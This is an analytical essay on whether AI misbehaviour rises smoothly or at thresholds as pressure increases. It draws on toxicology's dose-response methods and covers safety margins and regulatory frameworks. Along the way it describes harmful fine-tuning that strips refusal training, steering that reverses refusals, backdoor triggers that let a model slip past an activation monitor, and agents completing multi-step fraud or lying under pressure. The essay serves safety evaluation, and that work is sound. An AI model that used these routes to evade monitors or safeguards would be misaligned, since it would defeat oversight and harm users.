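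So many requests might have switched together because the model commits to refusing or answering in its first few words. If nearly all refusals open with the same few words, a change to the weights that makes those words slightly less likely than an alternative could turn most refusals into harmful answers at about the same point. Greedy decoding would make the switch complete, because it always picks the most likely next token, however small its lead.

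Later work defines and measures basins more precisely. *AsFT* (2025) defines a basin as the set of changes that keep the attack success rate at or below a chosen limit. By that definition, even a smoothly rising curve has a basin, which ends where the curve crosses the limit. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights. The paper uses this result to derive a minimum level of safety that depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Peng and colleagues scaled their changes to the size of each layer, so their distances are not directly comparable with the noise level reported here.

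A basin that is wide in random directions gives little protection against a targeted change to the weights. A formula in Peng and colleagues' paper implies that a random direction in a space of 7 billion weights overlaps with any particular direction by only about 0.001% on average, so even a large random change contains almost none of whatever specific change makes a model harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights in that specific direction, which is how six training steps could take Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

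### Which mechanisms predict a threshold?

The mechanisms differ both in the curves they predict and in how well researchers have tested them on dangerous behaviour:

| Mechanism | Predicted response | Evidence for dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | True threshold for one prompt, removed by sampling | Strong: harmful answers missed by greedy decoding appear with sampling |
| Early commitment | Smooth average, possibly steep, with all-or-nothing answers | Strong for harmful requests, mostly in older models |
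| Feedback | Steeper rise if weak; jump and hysteresis if strong | Unsafe history matters, but nobody has shown two stable states |
| Stable activation regions | Nearly flat, then steep | None: tested on ordinary text |
| Safety basins | Nearly flat, then steep | Good for random changes to weights, but not for harmful training |

Safety basins are the best candidate for something close to a threshold in dangerous behaviour. Repeating Peng and colleagues' experiment while recording the log-odds that a response opens with a refusal would show how close they come to one. If the log-odds fell steadily as the weights changed, the flat floor of the basin would be the low end of a sigmoid, hidden by greedy decoding. If the log-odds stayed level until near the basin's edge, the network would be absorbing small changes, which is the kind of mechanism that Zhang and colleagues require as evidence for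 a threshold.

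## Can scoring and averaging create or hide a jump?

Researchers produce most dose-response curves by scoring each answer or run and then averaging the scores over many prompts. All-or-nothing scoring can make a steady change look like a jump, and averaging can blend jumps on individual prompts into a smooth curve. A published average is therefore weak evidence for or against a threshold, and a proper test needs the results for each prompt.

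### When every step has to go wrong

Suppose an agent must take ten bad steps in a row to complete a fraud. If it takes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the fraud with probability p^10.

| Probability of each bad step | Average number of bad steps | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
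| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The average number of bad steps rises in proportion to p, but completed frauds are rare until p reaches about 80% and then quickly become common. At 50%, a researcher who ran the agent 100 times would have a 91% chance of seeing no completed fraud at all. The graph would then show a flat line at zero followed by a sudden rise. (Counting a run as a failure after any single bad step bends the curve the other way, as with repeated attacks.)

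Longer tasks exaggerate the effect. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues, who studied this relationship for ordinary tasks, write that small gains in accuracy make a difference beyond "a threshold", but the formula rises smoothly with accuracy.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent. If an agent that takes the first bad step always takes the other nine, a 50% chance of the first step means a 50% chance of fraud, and the scoring rule creates no jump. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes a way to check for independence, using coding tasks. If the repairs are independent, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time, so a measured rate of 10% would need further explanation.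 For harmful tasks, a measured rate well above the product of the separate rates would suggest that one bad step makes the next more likely.

### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers have mostly argued about scoring in the case of jumps that appear as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

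Their argument starts with a model's loss on a single token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting that token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If a test requires L correct tokens in a row, the chance of passing is the product of L such probabilities, which rises late and steeply, as in the fraud example. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the expected score is about L·(1 − p), which falls much more steadily.

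Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. When the whole answer had to be right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under the strict scoring. It had seemed to score zero because the original test was too small.

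"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92% of them appeared under one of two metrics. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and zero otherwise. The paper also created jumps deliberately through its choice of metric. For example, a family of image-compression networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the score was the number of images reproduced to within a fixed error.

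Jason Wei, the lead author of the original paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact answers are often what people want, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. On a task that involved transcribing words into a phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. This is compatible with the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which explicitly says that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones are mirages.

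Wei's point about exact answers seems even stronger for harm. A fraud that stops after nine of ten steps may cost the victim nothing, so developers have to keep the rate of completed frauds low. Partial credit can also hide a real jump. If an agent that always completes the nine preparatory steps starts making the final transfer in every run, its average score rises only from 90% to 100%, while the rate of completed frauds rises from zero to 100%.

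Even the rate of completed harm may be the wrong measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest multiplying that rate by the size of the harm, because more capable models can do more damage each time they misbehave. If the rate halved every year while the damage per incident tripled, expected harm would grow by 50% a year.

A developer can use one metric for decisions and another for forecasts. It would be hard to predict what came next just from knowing that completed frauds had risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, but a developer who knew p could calculate the fraud rate when p reaches 95%, provided the steps were independent. Wei doubted that this works in practice and had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict sudden changes in exact-match scores.

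### Smooth averages of sudden switches

Suppose a researcher tests two models on the same 100 prompts. In the switching model, each prompt never produces misbehaviour below its own threshold and always does above it. In the gradual model, the probability of misbehaviour follows the same sigmoid for every prompt.

| Dose | Average rate, both models | Switching model: prompts at 0% and at 100% | Gradual model: rate for every prompt |
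|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98 and 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 88 and 12 | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 50 and 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 12 and 88 | 88% |
| 5 | 98% | 2 and 98 | 98% |

The two models have identical average curves, although one has a threshold for every prompt and the other has none. Running each prompt once at each dose can't distinguish them, because both would misbehave on about 50 prompts at dose 3. Running each prompt 20 times at that dose would distinguish them. The switching model would misbehave in all 20 runs on half the prompts and in none on the rest. The gradual model would misbehave in 6 to 14 of the 20 runs on about 96% of prompts.

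Averaging also flattens curves that are steep but not true jumps. Suppose the rate for each prompt rises from 10% to 90% within one unit of dose, but the crossover points vary between prompts with a standard deviation of three units. The average then takes nearly eight units to rise from 10% to 90%. Its gentle slope mostly reflects how much the crossover points vary.

The same thing can happen with training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with its last layer randomly reset, and trained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the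 copies scored around 25% or more. An average over the copies at 10% would fall between the two groups, where few copies scored.

Scoring did not cause this split, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss instead of accuracy. They found something closer to a real threshold in a separate experiment, which trained small models to add numbers. Below a certain size, no model learned to add numbers longer than those in its training data. Above that size, a group of successful training runs appeared abruptly, and its share of all runs then grew gradually with size. Neither experiment involved misbehaviour, but the results are a good reason to repeat the training several times at each share of harmful data, because a developer who trains only once might get a well-behaved copy by luck.

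### Prompts that move the wrong way

Prompts can differ in the direction of their response as well as its timing. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours and tested each with 500 two-choice questions. Steering increased the log-odds of the target answer on average, but reduced them for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

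Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the examples used to build the vector all pointed in roughly the same direction. When the differences pointed in many directions, their average poorly represented any one question. These results compare steering at a single strength with no steering, so they show which way the answer to each question moved but not whether it moved gradually.

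When responses are this uneven, an average can mislead even about whether a push makes a model safer. Suppose every prompt starts at log-odds of −4, a rate of 1.8%. A push lowers the log-odds by 2 for two-thirds of the prompts and raises them by 2 for the rest. Most prompts are now safer and the average log-odds have fallen, yet the average rate has more than doubled, to 4.1%. This happens because the rate can fall by at most 1.8 points on one prompt but rises by 10 on another.

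Reversals can affect an even larger share of inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions in which a small change to a steering vector has an especially large effect on the model's loss. They call these directions sharp, although the loss changes smoothly along them. They then steered with only the part of an ordinary steering vector that lay along the sharp directions, typically 1–5% of its squared length. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four behaviours, steering at three layers in each, for a total of 36 conditions.

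In every condition, the model favoured the opposite of the intended behaviour on most inputs (53% to 100%). However, random directions also produced rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so only the 17 conditions above 86% are good evidence that the sharp directions differ from random ones. These include all three layers for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, each at 100%. The score was the probability of a target first token minus that of an opposing token, and under the paper's definition, an input counts as reversed whenever this difference is negative. That could include inputs where the model already preferred the opposing token before steering, which might explain the high rates for random directions.

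Azizi and colleagues averaged these rates over ten steering strengths, so they do not show whether individual inputs switched suddenly. Both the rates and a test on full answers still give further reason to plot prompts separately. In that test, an ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part raised the rate to 88–98%.

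### How to test for a threshold

A good test begins with closely spaced doses around the apparent jump. Suppose the rate goes from 12% to 88% over one unit of dose. Cutting the spacing to a tenth of a unit shrinks the largest step from 76 percentage points to about 10 if the curve is a sigmoid, but if the jump is real, the largest step stays at 76 points however close the doses are. Some experiments don't allow this comparison, such as the wage task, whose targets are widely spaced.

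Smaller steps take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference near the crossover point, a researcher needs about 400 runs at each dose. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.27%, which is one unit of log-odds higher, takes about 10,000. This second comparison matters more for a threshold in the toxicological sense, because it tests whether low doses have any effect. When the behaviour comes down to a single token, a researcher can read that token's probability directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

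Many researchers then compare a straight line with a broken line, which bends at some dose. This comparison is misleading if they fit the lines to percentages. For example, a perfect sigmoid has no threshold. If it is measured at seven equally spaced doses, with log-odds from −6 to 0, a straight line explains 78% of the variation in the percentages, while a line that stays flat up to the middle dose and then rises explains 97%. On the log-odds scale, the straight line fits perfectly.

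A common way to choose between the two is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower AIC is better, and an extra parameter lowers it only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1. If the researcher also searches for the best place to put the bend, the broken line has more chances to fit noise. Simulating data from the straight line and repeating the search shows how often the broken line gets the lower AIC by chance. A bend is evidence of a threshold only if the line is level before it.

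Researchers should make the same comparison for individual prompts, running each one enough times to estimate its rate. If many prompts have rates near 0% or 100% and few are in between, the prompts may be switching from one extreme to the other. Hartigan's dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used on their training runs, measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. Researchers have to apply it to rates, because single runs scored 0 or 1 always form two clusters. Two clusters of rates could also mean that some prompts are much riskier than others at every dose, so researchers should check whether the same prompts move from one cluster to the other as the dose rises.

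A hysteresis test that raises the dose and then lowers it needs a control conversation of the same length at a constant dose, because the text that accumulates during the test can change behaviour by itself. The researcher also needs to check coherence at every dose, because an incoherent model can produce a false drop in the measured behaviour.

### A threshold that did not hold up

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a threshold hypothesis that was preregistered and then tested on a larger dataset, which is rare. In the experiment, ten AI agents play residents of a facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. Some agents have a prompt telling them to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. The dose is the share of agents with this prompt, so raising it adds a safety measure rather than pressure to misbehave.

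Fukui's outcome measures are also unusual. The index of "collective pathology" adds standardised scores for private thoughts and sexual keywords, then subtracts the score for protective keywords. The "dissociation" index adds the scores for private thoughts and protective keywords, then subtracts the score for sexual keywords. The software detects private thoughts from brackets and asterisks. Counting keywords doesn't show whether an agent that mentions sex is going along with the coercion or objecting to it.

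A pilot in Japanese tested eleven shares of prompted agents, with two runs at each. The results suggested a threshold, among other patterns, but the pilot was far too small to show one. In the later Japanese runs, the pathology index was 1.5 higher with ten prompted agents than with none, and its standard deviation at a given share was between 1.3 and 2.2. With two runs per share, the difference between the average scores of neighbouring shares would typically vary by that much, so chance could easily produce a jump as large as the whole effect.

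The main test used 1,174 runs in 16 languages, with shares of 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. Fukui had decided beforehand to accept a threshold if the AIC for a line with a bend at 50% was more than 2 points lower than the AIC for a straight line. It was 1.5 points lower for pathology and 1.9 points higher for dissociation, so neither result met the criterion, though pathology came fairly close. If the bend added one parameter, a truly straight relationship would produce an improvement of 1.5 points or more about 6% of the time.

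Fukui's conclusion that the response is gradual and that "There is no safe dose" is broader than the test can support. Fukui tested for a bend only at 50% and included no shares between 0% and 30%, although in an earlier English experiment the largest change came between 0% and 20%. The prompt lowered pathology in eight languages but raised it or failed to lower it in the other eight. Fukui calls the increase "alignment backfire". In a combined fit, an upward bend in some languages could cancel a downward bend in others. The difference between the two groups of languages came almost entirely from the brackets and asterisks.

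Simple mixing would also produce a straight line. If the agents didn't influence each other, replacing an unprompted agent with a prompted one would change the group's counts by the same amount on average each time, even if the prompt had an all-or-nothing effect on each agent. The result is therefore modest evidence against a large bend at 50% in these two indices, and it doesn't show how a single model would respond to a gradually stronger push.

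## What safety margin does each shape of curve allow?

A safety margin is the distance between the doses a developer expects in use and the dose at which misbehaviour becomes unacceptable. Developers need one because some users will push a model harder than the testers did, for example with a longer prompt or a tighter deadline. The protection it gives depends on the shape of the curve. Tests at low doses reveal very little about that shape, but a few runs above the expected doses reveal far more.

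### Three forecasts from the same two tests

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs with no push and in 0.3% at dose 1, and some users will push it as far as dose 5. A straight line through the two results adds 0.2 percentage points for each unit of dose. A sigmoid through the same results adds 1.1 to the log-odds for each unit, which triples the odds.

| Dose | Straight line | Sigmoid | Threshold somewhere above dose 1 |
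|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% to 100% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% to 100% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 20% | 0.2% to 100% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 69% | 0.2% to 100% |

The last column starts at 0.2% because a true threshold above dose 1 requires the same rate at both tested doses. Equal rates are quite possible if each dose was tested in 1,000 runs, with one failure at dose 0 and three at dose 1. If the true rates were equal, at least three of the four failures would fall at dose 1 about 31% of the time. Even if the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is real, the rate could jump at some higher dose.

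Knowing that the curve is a sigmoid would hardly help, because four failures are too few to estimate its slope precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the rate at dose 5 would run from almost 0% to almost 100%. With 100,000 runs at each of the two doses, the interval would narrow to between 9% and 39%. But 100 runs at dose 5 itself, if 20 of them failed, would give an interval of 13% to 29% without assuming any shape. Those runs would also rule out the straight line, which would give only about one failure.

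### How far back is far enough?

Suppose a developer tested at a high dose of 10 and found a 10% rate of misbehaviour. The table shows how far the dose must fall to reach a lower rate under each of four curves. The sigmoid's log-odds rise by 1 per unit of dose, and the other three curves start from a baseline of zero.

| Highest dose that keeps the rate at or below | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
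| Straight line | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sigmoid | 7.6 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Threshold at dose 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

On a straight line, cutting the risk a hundredfold means cutting the dose a hundredfold. On the sigmoid, lowering the dose by one unit divides the odds by about 2.7 from any starting dose. On the threshold curve, lowering the dose from 10 to 9 removes all the added risk, and lowering it further makes no difference.

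No safety margin can bring the rate of misbehaviour below its baseline. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs even with no push, so a developer who needs a rate of one in a million can't achieve it by limiting the dose.

A straight-line forecast can underestimate or overestimate risk, depending on its direction. A line extended upwards from doses 0 and 1 predicted 1.1% at dose 5, where the sigmoid gives 20%. A line drawn down from 20% at dose 5 to 0.1% at dose 0 predicts 4% at dose 1, about 13 times the sigmoid's 0.3%. The second forecast is cautious only because the curve bends upwards. If misbehaviour rises quickly and then levels off, as Hu and colleagues' results on dishonesty suggest it might, a line drawn down from a high dose will underestimate the risk at low doses.

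A safety margin based on the average threshold is also too narrow when thresholds differ between prompts. If thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, 16% of prompts produce the dangerous behaviour at dose 8, 2.3% at dose 6 and 0.13% at dose 4. A developer would have to measure the margin from the most sensitive prompts, which a small test is most likely to miss.

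### Several modest pushes at once

Testers often vary one push at a time, but a real conversation can contain a deadline, a few bad examples and a hostile user at once. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −7, each push adds 2, and the developer accepts a rate of up to 1%. The model passes when each push is tested alone. The table compares two ways the pushes could combine.

| Pushes at once | Log-odds add | Extra risks add |
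|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 73% | 2.4% |

If log-odds add, the pushes together can raise the log-odds by 2.4 before the rate reaches 1%. Three equal pushes can add only 0.8 each, and one push of that size would by itself raise the rate from 0.09% to just 0.2%. Allowing each push on its own to raise the rate to 1% is therefore much too loose a limit.

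Toxicologists have the same difficulty with mixtures. In *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors*, Englehardt and Chiu (2019) add the doses of chemicals that act in the same way before applying the curve, but if the chemicals act separately, they apply the curve to each one and then combine the effects. They fitted both models to deaths among fish exposed as embryos to benzene and toluene, and could not rule out either from the data. The fit that assumed the chemicals act in the same way suggested that they partly cancelled each other out.

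Bigelow and colleagues' additive equation for language models covers only steering and examples, so applying it to deadlines or threats would be a guess. A developer could instead test the worst plausible combination directly, and 100 runs would easily distinguish 27% from 1.8%.

### How toxicologists set limits

Toxicologists usually extrapolate in the opposite direction. They give animals high doses, because the effects of low doses are often too rare to detect without using too many animals, and then estimate the risk to people at much lower doses.

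In their oldest method for setting a safe dose, toxicologists find the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose at which harm does not increase significantly. They divide that dose by uncertainty factors, traditionally 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

The weakness of this method is that a small study produces a higher limit. In the sigmoid from the first example, the true rate at dose 4 is 7.5%, about 75 times the baseline. With 50 runs at each dose, there is still roughly an 80% chance that this increase will not be statistically significant, so dose 4 could pass as a level with no observed effect. With 1,000 runs at each dose, the increase would probably be significant by dose 2, which would lower the limit to dose 1. An AI developer who reports the highest push at which no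 significant increase was found has the same incentive to test less.

The benchmark dose avoids this. Toxicologists fit a curve, find the dose that adds a set amount of harm, often 10%, and use the lower end of its confidence interval. More data narrows the interval, so better testing allows a higher limit. But the method needs data from many doses. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food*, a European food-safety assessment, accepted a rat study with 15 dose levels. It found no suitable study for another compound, which researchers had tested at only two doses with no untreated group. Most of the experiments on situational pressure would not meet that standard either.

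For chemicals that damage DNA, regulators have often assumed a straight line down to zero. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, explains that if a dose causes one extra cancer in 1,000 people, a thousandth of that dose would, on a straight line, cause one in a million. No dose would then be completely safe, so US regulators look for a "virtually safe dose", such as one that causes one extra case per million people over a lifetime. European regulators divide a benchmark dose by people's exposure and treat a ratio above 10,000 as a low concern. If the benchmark dose causes cancer in an extra 10% of people and the line is straight, a ratio of 10,000 corresponds to one extra case in 100,000.

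This linear no-threshold assumption is controversial. Calabrese (2022), in *Linear non-threshold (LNT) fails numerous toxicological stress tests*, argues that it has important limitations for predicting the effects of low doses. Idahosa-Taylor reports that in a study of 40,800 rainbow trout, the straight line put the dose that causes one extra liver cancer in a million at 0.126 parts per billion. Three curves that fitted the data well put it at 66, 158 and 186, or roughly 500 to 1,500 times higher. For stomach cancer, the three curves gave estimates that differed by a factor of 15. But a straight line can also underestimate the risk at low doses. In rodents exposed to vinyl chloride, tumours rose fastest at the lowest doses and then levelled off.

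### One chemical, two curves

The ED01 study, named after the dose that causes a 1% increase in tumours, was the largest attempt to measure the bottom of such a curve in mice. The US National Center for Toxicological Research gave 24,192 female mice food containing 0 to 150 parts per million (ppm) of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical that causes cancer.

According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), liver tumours increased in a straight line with dose and bladder tumours did not, although DNA damage rose in a straight line in both organs. The likely reason is that bladder tumours also needed the cells to multiply faster, which happened only above 60 ppm, whereas DNA damage was detectable at 5 ppm.

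Scientists have disagreed about whether the bladder curve has a true threshold. According to Idahosa-Taylor, the study's investigators dismissed the idea, while a task force of the Society of Toxicology concluded that doses below 60 ppm had no effect on bladder tumours. Later reviewers found that the threshold looked stronger when only one axis was logarithmic than when both were. They also calculated that confirming a change as small as the one seen at 30 ppm would have taken about 27,000 mice at that dose alone, more than the whole study used.

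A smooth curve can also explain the bladder data. Englehardt and Chiu fitted one with no threshold and found that the data were far more S-shaped than the standard cancer models allow. On their curve for mice at 33 months, raising the dose by a quarter, from 60 to 75 ppm, increases the tumour rate about twelvefold, from about 1.4% to about 17%. For someone setting a limit, a curve this steep is nearly as dangerous as a jump, so where the rise begins matters much more than whether it strictly counts as a threshold.

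A study of more than 4,000 rats found a similar contrast. Idahosa-Taylor reports that liver tumours rose in proportion to dose below 1 ppm, whereas tumours of the oesophagus did not. Untreated rats often developed liver tumours but never oesophageal ones, so in the liver the chemicals may have strengthened a process already under way. Even a small push on such a process should add some risk. A language model that occasionally misbehaves without any push is more like the liver than the oesophagus.

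The shape of a curve therefore depends on the type of harm as well as the cause. A developer who finds that flattery rises gently with pressure can't assume that blackmail does too.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that AI researchers have no agreed unit of dose. A milligram of a chemical per kilogram of body weight means the same in any laboratory, but what a steering strength of 2 means depends on the vector and the model, and the distance between two levels of pressure depends on who wrote the messages. Dividing a limit by 10 therefore has a clear meaning for a chemical but not for a threat of shutdown.

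One remedy would be to measure every push by how much it adds to the log-odds of a reference behaviour. A deadline that adds 1 would then count the same as five bad examples that together add 1. The ED01 results suggest a problem, since the same dose affected two organs differently. Likewise, a deadline and a set of bad examples could affect flattery equally but fraud unequally, and each type of misbehaviour would then need its own scale.

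AI developers also have no equivalent of toxicology's uncertainty factors. Toxicologists chose those factors after long experience with many chemicals in animals and people, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and new training may change the slope of the curve as well as the baseline. An attacker may also try thousands of prompts to find the one that works, while exposure to a chemical isn't normally aimed at the most sensitive person.

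Other differences make AI easier to test. Developers can test the model they intend to release, so they need no safety factor for differences between species, and they can restore it to exactly the same state after every run. They can also repeat tests many more times. Angell and colleagues put each of their questions to a model 10,000 times, whereas a test with 27,000 mice at one dose was not feasible. Developers can also test doses well above those they expect, which toxicologists could never do deliberately with people, but they have to check that the model is still coherent at those doses.

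### Measuring the distance from inside

Testing shows where a model would fail on average, but an operator would also want to know how close a particular conversation is to failure. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil. Before the model began its answer, they measured how far its activations already pointed along the vector, without adding the vector themselves. They found that this measurement predicted how strongly the trait would appear in the answer.

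*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the same idea to warn users when a model's behaviour is drifting. It calculates

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the model's activations at the last token of the user's prompt, v is the trait vector, and ‖v‖ is the vector's length. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

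This score uses the same unit as steering strength. In the earlier two-number example, the evil vector was (2, 0) and a prompt's activations were (0.5, 4), so its score was 0.25. Steering at strength 2 changed the activations to (4.5, 4) and raised the score to 2.25. If the crossover point were at a score of 3, the unsteered prompt would be 2.75 units away from it and the steered one 0.75. The score could also provide the missing unit of dose, because a deadline that raised it by 1 would count as one unit of steering.

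This would work only if prompts with the same score led to the same rate of misbehaviour, however they reached that score. Researchers could check this by bringing a model to the same score with steering, with examples and with pressure, then comparing the rates. They would also need to measure the crossover point separately for each behaviour.

So far the evidence shows only that such scores correlate with traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that activations moved steadily along an evil vector as answers expressed the trait more strongly. But the study measured this during the answer, which is too late for a warning. A score can also correlate well with behaviour across very different prompts, such as instructions to be kind and to be evil, but be too imprecise to predict whether one more message will trigger dangerous behaviour.

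Another experiment by Su and colleagues shows that a safety margin can disappear suddenly. They fine-tuned models on 500 harmful answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally without the trigger but expressed the trait strongly when it was present. A monitor that read a prompt without the trigger might therefore show a comfortable margin, even though adding a single word would be enough to eliminate it.

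Gradual drift is easier to catch. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models moved from their usual assistant persona in conversations that led to harm, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts. A single jailbreak caused the shift in some conversations, slow escalation in others, and the subject itself in still others. When the researchers replayed the conversations and kept the activations within a set limit, the models caused less harm. The limit works like a safety margin inside the model because it restricts the internal effect of whatever the user writes.

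Toxicology gives a reason to choose carefully which internal quantity to monitor. In the ED01 mice, DNA damage rose steadily from low doses and did not predict the steep rise in bladder tumours above 60 ppm, whereas cell growth changed at about that dose. In the trout, DNA damage rose less steeply than the number of tumours, and the researchers concluded that it could not reliably predict risk at very low doses. The gradient norm seems to have been a similarly poor choice in Rao and colleagues' training runs, where it peaked at the wrong time. A useful monitor has to measure something that changes before the behaviour does and predicts when the behaviour will change.

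### What rules and company frameworks require

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must define levels of risk in advance and apply this margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and people may get round its safeguards.

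The chapter doesn't specify a number for the margin or require a dose-response curve. Developers may express the risk itself in words such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own limit on acceptable risk, although they can't change it just before a release. Two companies could therefore use very different margins and both comply.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies' frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. These thresholds indicate how much damage a model could do, but not how hard someone must push it before it misbehaves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that they also differ substantially between companies and that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has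 crossed one.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting limits at a "substantial" level of risk, to leave a margin before the risk becomes "severe". That is sensible when nobody can measure the risk precisely, but the gap between the two levels could be one unit of log-odds or five.

Some companies do set limits on behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two from xAI: a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits apply only at the level of push used in the test, and neither restricts how quickly the rate may rise beyond that level. If one more unit of push tripled the odds, as in the first example, a model just under the first limit would go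 from 5% to 14%, and to 32% after a second unit. The dishonesty limit is at the crossover point, where one more unit would raise the rate from 50% to 75%.

The EU's chapter requires developers, before releasing a model, to give the EU's AI Office details of their safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. Developers with a measured curve could state those conditions as a dose. For example, they could report that, with an urgent deadline, fraud stayed below 1% of runs with up to 30 bad examples and passed 1% at about 40.

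## Can a low rate in testing be scaled up to deployment?

A developer who tests a model with pushes as strong as those it will meet in use still has to predict what will happen when far more people use it. This differs from extrapolating to stronger pushes because only the number of uses grows. If the average risk per use stays the same, a rate of 0.01% means 100 failures in a million uses. But most tests are too small to measure such a rate, and users create situations the tests did not include.

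Researchers can now estimate some failure rates that are far too low for ordinary testing to detect, often to within a factor of three. But these estimates apply only to the mix of situations tested, and a small change in that mix can shift the failure rate by more than the statistical error.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

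(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when testing has found no failures. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write safer code for comparing secret passwords. The original and fine-tuned models each typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so the test could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

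The runs also have to be independent draws from the situations that will occur in use. A test that runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 runs, but it reveals little about other prompts. If the model never fails in this test, the rule of three, applied to the 30 prompts instead of the 3,000 runs, still allows for the model to fail often on up to 10% of prompts in deployment.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

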